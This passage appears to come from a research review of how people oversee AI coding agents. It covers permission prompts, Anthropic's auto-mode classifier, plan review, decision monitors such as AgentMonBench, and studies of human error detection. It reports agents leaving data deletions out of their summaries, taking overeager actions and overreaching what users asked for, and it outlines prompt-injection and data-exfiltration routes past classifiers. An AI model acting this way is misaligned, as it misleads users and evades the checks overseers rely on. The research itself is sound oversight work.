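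The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But the 7% miss rate also includes those examples. If the classifier had started with a 12% miss rate on the unseen attacks, it would have ended nearer 8%. Out of 1,000 attacks, it would still miss about 60 of the 120 it originally missed, plus about 18 it had previously caught.

Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. But unwanted actions in ordinary use aren't necessarily easier to catch. The earlier version missed 17% of real overeager actions, compared with 5.7% of artificial data leaks, perhaps because an overeager action looks more like what the user asked for.

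Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against the company's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks off, so most of the resistance probably comes from the models themselves. The effect of automated review is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

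In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but he wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The command that starts the helper looks routine, but the helper is malicious and sends away all the data it can reach. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

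Such isolation, called a sandbox, does not depend on anyone recognising a bad action. Anthropic objects that a sandbox takes work to maintain, because users must configure each new capability and many tasks need network access. Users can combine a sandbox with auto mode, which seems sensible wherever the agent can do its job inside the sandbox.

### Where a person still has to look

Anthropic does not offer auto mode as a replacement for careful review. In March it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who already approved every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

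They can do this without giving up auto mode. An ask rule brings up a permission prompt for a chosen command, such as pushing code, and leaves the rest to the classifier. Anthropic warns that the rule matches the wording of the command, so a push written in another form might not trigger the prompt. These prompts could be rare. In the February study, Claude judged 0.8% of the actions taken through Anthropic's developer service to be irreversible. At that rate, a user would see eight prompts in 1,000 actions, few enough that she might read them.

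A question from the agent about missing answers would help the survey researcher more than the ability to interrupt. Interrupting would save her result only if she was following the trace when `dropna()` appeared and understood what it would do to her data. But auto mode makes such a question less likely. According to its documentation, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's request explicitly relies on them. In February, Anthropic had called stopping to ask questions an important kind of oversight.

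## The case for reviewing plans, decisions and alternatives

A run of several hundred actions may contain only a handful of choices that change its result. A supervisor who can't read everything should therefore review those choices and skip most of the commands. This also lets people judge what they understand. The survey researcher may be a poor judge of a Python script, but nobody is better placed to decide whose incomes her figure should describe.

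An approval step or a classifier will seldom bring her that decision, because both mainly guard against damage and the cleaning script does none.

### How a decision differs from an action

Running the cleaning script is one action, but it carries out two decisions, to drop every row with a gap and to print the mean without a row count. The agent then left the deletions out of its final message, which is a decision that doesn't appear in any command. One decision can also cover many actions. If an agent runs twelve scripts to clean twelve tables by the same rule, a user who approves each script answers the same question twelve times.

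Nobody can tell from the command alone whether the decision matters. Here `dropna()` shifts the mean by $3,000, but it would hardly change the mean if only two of the 1,000 respondents had skipped a question.

Sun and colleagues describe a decision in three short sentences, covering what the agent did, the effect and what the user should confirm. For the survey, that might read: "The agent removed every respondent with a missing answer. This left out 240 people who had given their income. The user should confirm whether the mean should cover only people who answered every question."

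That is already far more useful than a request to run a script. But the researcher would still have to think of the alternatives herself and work out what difference they make. A fuller record would spare her both:

| Part of the record | In the survey case |
|---|---|
| What the agent chose | Remove every row with a missing answer |
| Which alternatives were open | Keep everyone who gave an income, or keep all 1,000 and estimate the 120 missing incomes |
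| What each would change | $42,000 over 640 people; $39,000 over 880; about $38,000 over 1,000, if the 120 earn as much as the 240 whom the script dropped |
| The evidence | The line containing `dropna()`, the row counts before and after, and the mean income of the 240 |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Yes, while the original file survives, though not for a colleague who has already used the figure |

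The alternatives take almost no compute here. If each one required training a model for a week, the agent could only estimate their effects. The researcher should also be able to open the evidence herself, because the agent that overlooked the problem may be the one writing the record. A short list of options can also influence her decision.

### Reviewing a plan before work starts

Settling a choice takes the least effort before the agent has acted on it. Mozannar and colleagues built Magentic-UI around this idea. Its lead agent first asks a question if the request isn't clear enough, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and the agent starts only when she presses or types "Accept".

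Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that reviewing an agent's plan before it starts helps users in several ways. A user who reads the plan may notice that the agent has misunderstood her request, which is much easier to fix before a run of several hours than after it. She can also add what she knows. For example, an agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might sensibly plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it. She may also be better than the agent at planning in her field. Once she has agreed to the steps, she may be able to follow the run less closely.

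They also had to choose how to write the plan. A Python program could express anything the agent might do, but most users would struggle to read it. Plain sentences are easier to check but leave out more detail, so a user can approve a step as vague as "clean the data."

Cocoa, a system for scientific research tasks, has a similar plan editor, in which the user can assign each step to herself or to the agent. The survey researcher could take the cleaning step and leave the rest. According to Mozannar and colleagues, though, Cocoa doesn't let the agent hand a step back during the run or revise the plan once planning is over. That would be a problem in the survey case. An agent that hasn't opened the file can't know that 360 rows have gaps, so the plan would include a decision about them only if somebody had foreseen the problem. Letting the agent inspect the data before it plans would help,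 as would reviewing the plan again when the agent finds something unexpected.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) adds plan review to agents that otherwise run in a text terminal. It opens a browser page with one card for each step, which the user can edit, reorder or delete. In the paper's demonstration, Claude Code planned the training of an image classifier. In the terminal, the agent asked which programming framework to use, and the user had to answer without seeing the later steps. On the browser page, she saw the whole plan, from setup to final evaluation. She added instructions to save the model every ten passes through the data, save the version that scored best on validation data, and keep the graphics processor more than 90% busy. The agent then carried out the amended plan.

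The example shows that the mechanism works, but Zhuang and colleagues ran no controlled study, so nobody knows whether users of the cards find more mistakes. The cards also have labels for the type of action, such as a file operation or code execution. These labels would help the researcher find the cleaning step, but she wouldn't learn from them that the step changes which people her survey describes.

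### What rejected plans do and don't show

People seem to engage more with plans than with permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the permission prompts, and interprets this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely.

That is a reasonable reading, but the rejection rate is the share of all plans that users turn down, while the detection rate is the share of faulty plans that they turn down. If 20 plans in 100 are faulty and users reject 39, those 39 could include all 20 faulty plans, for a detection rate of 100%, or only four of them, for a rate of 20%. The same distinction applies to prompts.

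Users can also reasonably reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds, remembered another requirement or prefer a different approach. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a shell command does. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many plans the 39% figure covers. The figure is decent evidence that users treat plans as open to discussion, but it doesn't show whether they find the errors.

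An experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card, booking a repair and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as it ran, some could do both and some could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulated environment.

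After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. At the planning stage, the researchers counted a participant's judgment as well placed if they trusted a plan with a perfect quality rating or distrusted a plan with a lower one. The agent's original plans were correct for three tasks and imperfect for three, so a participant who trusted them all would have been right about half the time.

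Involving users helped repair imperfect plans and execution errors, and could improve the results, but it didn't make their trust more accurate. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. Users who took part also needed more mental effort and were less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks they made the plan worse.

The agent's model was already old at the time, and today's models write better plans, but it is unclear whether that helps, since a better-written plan is also more convincing when it contains a mistake. The format of the study matters more. Each main step of a plan had to contain exactly one action, and a plan that broke this rule received a low rating, so participants had to learn a notation as well as judge the content. They were also reviewing plans for other people's errands, such as booking a flight for tomorrow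 for somebody whose important meeting was next Wednesday. The study classes the agent's plan for this task as correct because it follows the instructions, though a real traveller would want to know about the gap between the dates. The survey researcher has an advantage over these participants because she knows what her figure is for.

### Who makes the decisions now

Reviewing an agent's decisions is necessary only if the agent makes some of the important choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the largest count of which decisions people make and which the agent makes. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

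A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each to the user or to Claude. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about 10 actions per user message overall, compared with 8 when the user kept control of execution and 16 when Claude did most of the planning.

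Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. The survey case fits that division badly. Dropping incomplete rows is a choice about code, so the model would probably classify it as execution, yet it determines whom the figure describes. The study also counts decisions without weighting them by importance. In a session with ten planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, the average shares would leave Claude with three planning decisions and 32 execution decisions. If only one in ten of those 35 were consequential, the user would have three or four to review, but couldn't identify them from the percentages.

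The same study supports the idea that a supervisor's main contribution is knowledge of the subject. The model also rated how much expertise users showed in the task. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spotted the case it handled wrongly. Novices' sessions reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Writing software for a living mattered less. In sessions that produced code, users who did so succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

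The comparison accounts for the type and estimated value of the work, among other things, but it can't show that expertise caused the success. The model's estimates of expertise were based partly on what users asked Claude to check and on who corrected whom, so a session that is going well may make its user look more expert. The definition of "verified" is also loose. It includes the user's explicit approval as well as passing tests, so the researcher's session could have counted as a verified success if she had thanked the agent for its $42,000.

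### Showing decisions while the agent works

Since plans miss whatever the agent discovers later, some designs show the user decisions during the run. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, built a side panel called Sidecar for the minute or so people spend waiting for an agent. A second, faster model reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning and its code as they appear, and adds two kinds of card to the panel. Decision cards show choices the agent made that the user's prompt had left open, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. Explore cards suggest directions the user hasn't considered, such as tracking the guests' allergies. Each card links to the evidence behind it, and the panel can't change the agent's work without the user.

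Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web applications, once with Sidecar and once without. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of alone was 6 with Sidecar and 4 without it. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One said the cards had pointed to "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about."

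Reviewing took effort, and the median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5. One participant, while following up a suggestion, saw the next one coming and felt caught in a loop of thinking ahead. Another, a designer with no coding background, wanted to know where the agent had found its spacing and font, but got cards about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent. So a decision that one user needs to see may be unhelpful to another, even within the same task.

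The study by Pu and colleagues makes a fair case that people will consider alternatives when software makes them readily available, at least over an hour of use. It didn't measure whether the finished work was better or how many unwanted decisions people overlooked, and five participants said their interest was partly due to novelty.

### Testing whether software can find the decisions

Reviewing a few decisions saves attention only if somebody picks the right few. If the researcher has to search the trace for them, she is back to reading everything. AgentMonBench, which Sun and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether language models can do the picking. A model in this role, which they call a monitor, has to identify consequential decisions in software work and point to the evidence. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples:

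- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a task. The team took detailed descriptions of software projects and deleted 484 conditions, leaving the code alone. The monitor must find behaviour in the code that the shortened description no longer covers. In one illustration, the missing condition is how to score unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking of models.
- **SilentSwap** keeps the description and changes the code. Each project contains five substitutions, such as replacing an exact match with a looser comparison of meaning. The project's existing tests still pass. For each change, the team wrote an extra test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered version, which proves that the behaviour really differs.
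- **FeedbackTrace** comes from real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees everything up to the objection and must name the decision that provoked it. In one illustration, an agent tidying up after a session puts saved data at risk of deletion when the user needed to keep it.

The survey mistake could appear in any of the three. It would resemble a case in SpecGAP if the researcher had never mentioned missing answers, in SilentSwap if she had asked for everyone with an income and the script did something else, and in FeedbackTrace if she complained afterwards.

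The team compared monitors that read the material in its raw form with monitors that used an evidence graph. An ordinary program builds the graph, without calling a language model. It works roughly like this:

1. The program cuts the material into small pieces, such as a statement in the code, a paragraph of the agent's reply, or a tool request together with its result. Each piece keeps a label and its original location.
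2. It groups pieces that belong to the same activity. In code, a group holds a condition, an operation and a result. In a trace, it holds what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported.
3. It collects related groups, for instance all those in one function or one user request, and links the collections. A link might record that one function calls another, or that a later request refers back to an earlier one.
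4. It shows the monitor the relevant parts. For code, the monitor picks files from a list ranked against the task description, and the program adds whatever is one link away. For a trace, it arranges the whole history by request. The monitor then makes its own judgment.

In the survey case, the graph would show the request for a mean, the script with `dropna()` and the message reporting $42,000 side by side. The monitor would still have to notice what was missing from the message.

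Scores run from 0 to 1. Two of the measures are F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (the share of the monitor's reports that are right) with recall *R* (the share of what it should find that it does report) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A monitor that made ten reports and correctly identified four of five missing requirements would have a precision of 0.4, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.53. Where a score depends on meaning, two other language models graded the answers and the team averaged their grades. The table gives the highest score any of the eight monitors reached on each measure.

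| Part and metric | What it measures | Best, raw material | Best, evidence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: semantic F1 | Finding the missing requirements, with half credit for partial matches | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| SpecGAP: question quality | Whether the monitor's question to the user would settle a requirement it found | 0.927 | 0.959 |
| SpecGAP: localization F1 | Finding the code that implements those requirements | 0.501 | 0.603 |
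| SilentSwap: localization score | Overlap with the altered lines, if the file and function are right | 0.560 | 0.708 |
| SilentSwap: localization correctness | 1 for locating all five changes, 0.5 for three or four, otherwise 0 | 0.510 | 0.605 |
| SilentSwap: change correctness | 1 for explaining all five changes, 0.5 for four, otherwise 0 | 0.690 | 0.730 |
| FeedbackTrace: verification point alignment | 1 for the same decision, effect and question to the user, 0.5 for a partial match, otherwise 0 | 0.513 | 0.518 |
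| FeedbackTrace: evidence support | 1 if the cited evidence directly proves the whole point, 0.5 if it only helps, otherwise 0 | 0.588 | 0.598 |
| FeedbackTrace: evidence hit rate | Share of cases with at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.550 | 0.610 |

The graph helps most when the monitor has to find something in a body of code. On FeedbackTrace, the part closest to real supervision, it barely raises the best score for naming the decision, though it helps some weaker monitors more. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's score rises from 0.378 to 0.480.

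GLM-5.3 scored highest at naming the decision that users objected to. Even with the graph, it failed to identify that decision fully in 55 of 100 sessions according to one grader and 66 according to the other. Some of those answers were partly right, and the scores imply that it missed the decision entirely in about 31 sessions by the first grader's count and 41 by the second's. On SpecGAP, the best monitor, Kimi K3, failed on a little over half of the 484 missing requirements. On SilentSwap, GLM-5.3 failed to locate between 111 and 118 of the 500 changes.

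Sun and colleagues checked the FeedbackTrace failures of three monitors and found that the monitors had read about the relevant events every time but failed to recognise which decision mattered. More searching wouldn't have fixed this. With raw material, the monitors' average evidence hit rate fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third. The graph raised the rate by about 11 points on the longest sessions, which are also the hardest for a person to read.

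All eight monitors ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning. But the instructions in these main tests made the task easier in one way, by stating that every FeedbackTrace session contained a consequential decision and that every SilentSwap project contained exactly five changes. A monitor in daily use would have to work out whether there was anything to report.

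When the team tested that separately, on 50 sessions with such a decision and 50 without, GLM-5.3 with the graph flagged 54% of the sessions with one and 16% of those without. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%, which is close to flagging everything. In real use, probably fewer than half of sessions contain a decision worth raising. If one in ten did, GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 54 out of 1,000 sessions and wrongly flag 144, so nearly three in four alerts would be false. Luna would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 756. A user who received so many false alerts would soon treat them the way she treats permission prompts.

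FeedbackTrace also contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. The shortcut in the fruit fly experiment gave an acceptable answer, so it would not have entered such a collection unless someone had reviewed the method. The benchmark therefore can't measure how well monitors find the mistakes that people overlook and most need a monitor to catch.

Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to Codex and ran five small research tasks with and without it. In one, the agent had to choose a setting for a classifier, and the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (here, the share of positive cases that the classifier finds) mattered more. Raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased accuracy from 70% to 80% but cut recall from 100% to 33%. Working alone, Codex chose accuracy and explained its assumption after delivering the result. With the review system, it stopped and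 asked the user to decide. The user also chose accuracy, but someone screening for a disease would probably have chosen recall.

In another task, one version of a classifier got 90 of 120 cases right, against 86 for the baseline. Codex alone delivered the new version as an improvement. With the review system, Codex traced the extra training data and found that eight of the 80 added examples were altered copies of the validation records used for scoring. It told the user and kept the baseline. The team ran each version of each task only once. The review system also made Codex stop at set points and work through a checklist, so the graph may account for only part of the difference.

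## Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

Approving actions, interrupting a run and reviewing decisions all depend on a person recognising a mistake when they see it. In the rule for when to ask first, *q* was the chance that a person notices a wrong action when asked, and its value has so far been a guess.

The measured rates at which people catch an agent's mistakes range from about 5% to about 65%. The studies differed so much in their participants, mistakes and interfaces that an average would mean little, but comparing them gives some idea of which mistakes people notice.

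### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic ran the largest test, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

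The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only six did the tester refuse one that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
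| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Based on their own refusal rate, they would have refused about 16 if their misses had nothing to do with the classifier's. The commands that got past the classifier probably looked more innocent to people too.

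Suppose one prompt in 200 is dangerous. The 1,053 dangerous commands would then be among about 210,000 prompts, and a person who read everything the classifier allowed would stop one more dangerous command for about every 35,000 prompts. If each interruption costs a dollar, the review is worth the money only if finding the damage late costs more than about $35,000. A more careful reader would stop more of the commands.

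Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these percentages compare different people, and the drop may reflect differences between them as well as fatigue. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly reaches the fiftieth sooner and might have missed the command at any point. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap or how many testers had seen 50 prompts by then.

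The project was artificial, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer who might lose her own database would probably read more closely. But these testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was obvious, both of which should have made them more likely to catch it.

The experiment also covers only one type of error, so it doesn't show how often people would notice `dropna()` in a cleaning script. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a person who refused everything would have scored 100%. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome. The miss rate in people's own work could be quite different from 86%, but even a much lower rate would mean these prompts aren't a reliable safeguard.

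### What a prompt tells the person

An independent experiment gave a much higher figure. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Participants refused about 60% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

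Approval varied widely by action. Only seven of the 34 participants let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would be glad of that call, so approving it isn't clearly a mistake. But Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as overreach, whether or not the participant liked it.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. But participants also had more reason to stay alert, because more than a third of the actions were overreach. They spent less than two and a half minutes in total making decisions, too little time for much fatigue. A real user might approve hundreds of sound actions before seeing a bad one.

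Another 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory because participants' rules determined which prompts they saw, and some of the group were recruited later, without random assignment. The rule-writers reported about as much control as the other participants.

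Prompts in real use are often harder to judge than Yan's. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). In one case, the agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The survey researcher would have the same trouble with a request to run `clean.py`. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often a prompt prevented harm.

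A clear prompt can also omit context that the user needs to judge an action. An agent might ask to copy a customer list into a shared folder without mentioning that it made the folder public ten steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a screen that restates what the user wanted, shows the exact action and explains the combined consequence of that action and the earlier ones. People who used it approved fewer unsafe actions, understood more and decided faster than people who had a log with the same evidence. The sample was too small to confirm the difference in unsafe approvals, but the comparison is useful because both groups had the relevant facts.

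Deliberate deception makes an agent's mistakes even harder to catch. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception that reached them through an agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and easy ways to check claims.

### Reviewing a finished answer

Many people would rather leave the agent alone and check its answer at the end. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined this in three studies of 12 people each, using Microsoft's web agent, Magentic-UI. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some familiarity with agents.

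The first study appears to draw on the same sessions as the Magentic-UI study by Mozannar and colleagues, so it isn't separate confirmation of their findings. Participants ran three tasks at once. Among the attempts that ran to completion, the result was wrong in:

- one of nine when the task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart
- five of ten when it was to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site
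- ten of twelve when it was to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes

These are failures of the person and the agent together, so a low rate may just mean that the agent made few mistakes. The aquarium task is better evidence of what people notice. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

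Reading the log didn't guarantee that people caught mistakes either. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said that this rather defeated the point, but trusted the agent anyway.

For the second study, the researchers designed three ways to summarise a finished run. The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether answers were correct and could consult the full trace.

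| Design | What the reviewer sees | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

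The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each design also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier tasks.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the survey task would read "load the file, clean it, compute the mean", which is what a competent analyst would do. A list of assumptions could include "the mean covers only people who answered every question", which the researcher could object to at once.

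In the third study, the team combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement or assumption led to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this interface and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new interface, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. The paper's averages are consistent with the whole gain coming from participants rejecting two fewer right answers, while they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface.

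### What a study of 12 people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report their results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. For two separate sets of judgments, the formula is

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *S*

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages with the new and the standard interface, *S* is the pooled standard deviation, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that stops small samples from exaggerating the effect.

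When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second reduction gives a *g* of about −0.65 after applying a correction of 0.97. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Standard | New | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
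|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Accuracy, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when people missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it stretches from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit, so the study was too small to tell whether the interface helps, harms or makes no difference. The gain in speed is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero.

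Only the rise in false confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. It is also one of several comparisons, any of which might have excluded zero by chance. The 22 judgments behind it came from at most 12 people, so they aren't fully independent.

By a standard power calculation, a study in which 12 people try both versions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 0.9 or larger. Detecting a medium effect of 0.5 would take about 34 people. Twelve people are enough to discover that a kind of failure happens and to hear people's explanations for it, which is mostly what these studies offer.

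The checklists may explain the false confidence. The researchers wrote them by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark beside it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. That may have hidden a difference between the interfaces, and few people would redo an agent's work every day.

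### Mistakes that look like success

When an agent makes a silent mistake, no failing test or error message shows a person where to look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared silent mistakes with visible ones by giving 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed.

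Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded gaze, heart signals and screen activity, and found that how vigilant people felt did not always match how vigilant they were.

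In the team's earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several said they had realised they weren't checking properly only when something went visibly wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it", but a script that runs gives the survey researcher no such warning.

Experienced developers know that agents make mistakes, but many still take shortcuts when reviewing agents' work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four common shortcuts.

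Some read only the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This saves a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from its plan or, as with "clean the data", follow it in a way the user would reject.

Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests, people would never need to look at the source code. They would then depend entirely on the tests, which cover only what somebody thought to check. In the SilentSwap projects that Sun and colleagues built, every altered program still passed its existing tests.

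Skimming was also common. One developer glanced over the names and inputs of functions before submitting code, to see whether each was needed. Skimming can reveal code that looks out of place, but `dropna()` does not look out of place, so a reader can miss it.

Finally, developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but two agents could easily make the same mistake, such as dropping incomplete rows.

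One reason was that developers took longer to understand code they hadn't written, and there was a lot of it. Another was that after asking the agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. Some were much stricter when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues would rely on them to explain how it worked, while others let the agent run freely on prototypes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another interview and survey study of software practitioners, likewise found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue.

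Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched an agent while it worked. The interviews also can't show how many mistakes the shortcuts let through, because developers can't report defects they missed.

### More changes than people can read

Even a good reviewer can only find mistakes in work she has time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

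By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labeled about 90% of them as written by AI. The pool of human reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

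The change is larger than these percentages suggest because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. On that scale, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People were reviewing more than before, but not enough to keep up with the growth.

A careful reviewer may find nothing to say, so approval without a comment doesn't prove carelessness. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, which looks like people spreading the same effort over more pull requests. However, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

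The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who had just merged AI-written code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the mistakes. But people reverse or fix code only after someone notices a problem, so these measures miss the mistakes at issue here, which are the ones nobody notices. He, Agarwal and colleagues say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

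This was one company that was keen on AI and set no limit on its developers' AI spending. Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects and finds that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

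Automated review doesn't seem to have made it easier for developers to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines 24 interviews with a survey, reports that developers found AI review helpful for quality and speed, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up. Teams under the most pressure may be the first to adopt it, so this doesn't show that the tools fail. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review the code.

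### What would settle the question

Researchers have yet to plant several kinds of errors in people's own work and test whether they catch them. Anthropic's testers had no stake in the project, Yan's participants supervised a simulated day, and the interviewed developers could only describe mistakes they had eventually noticed.

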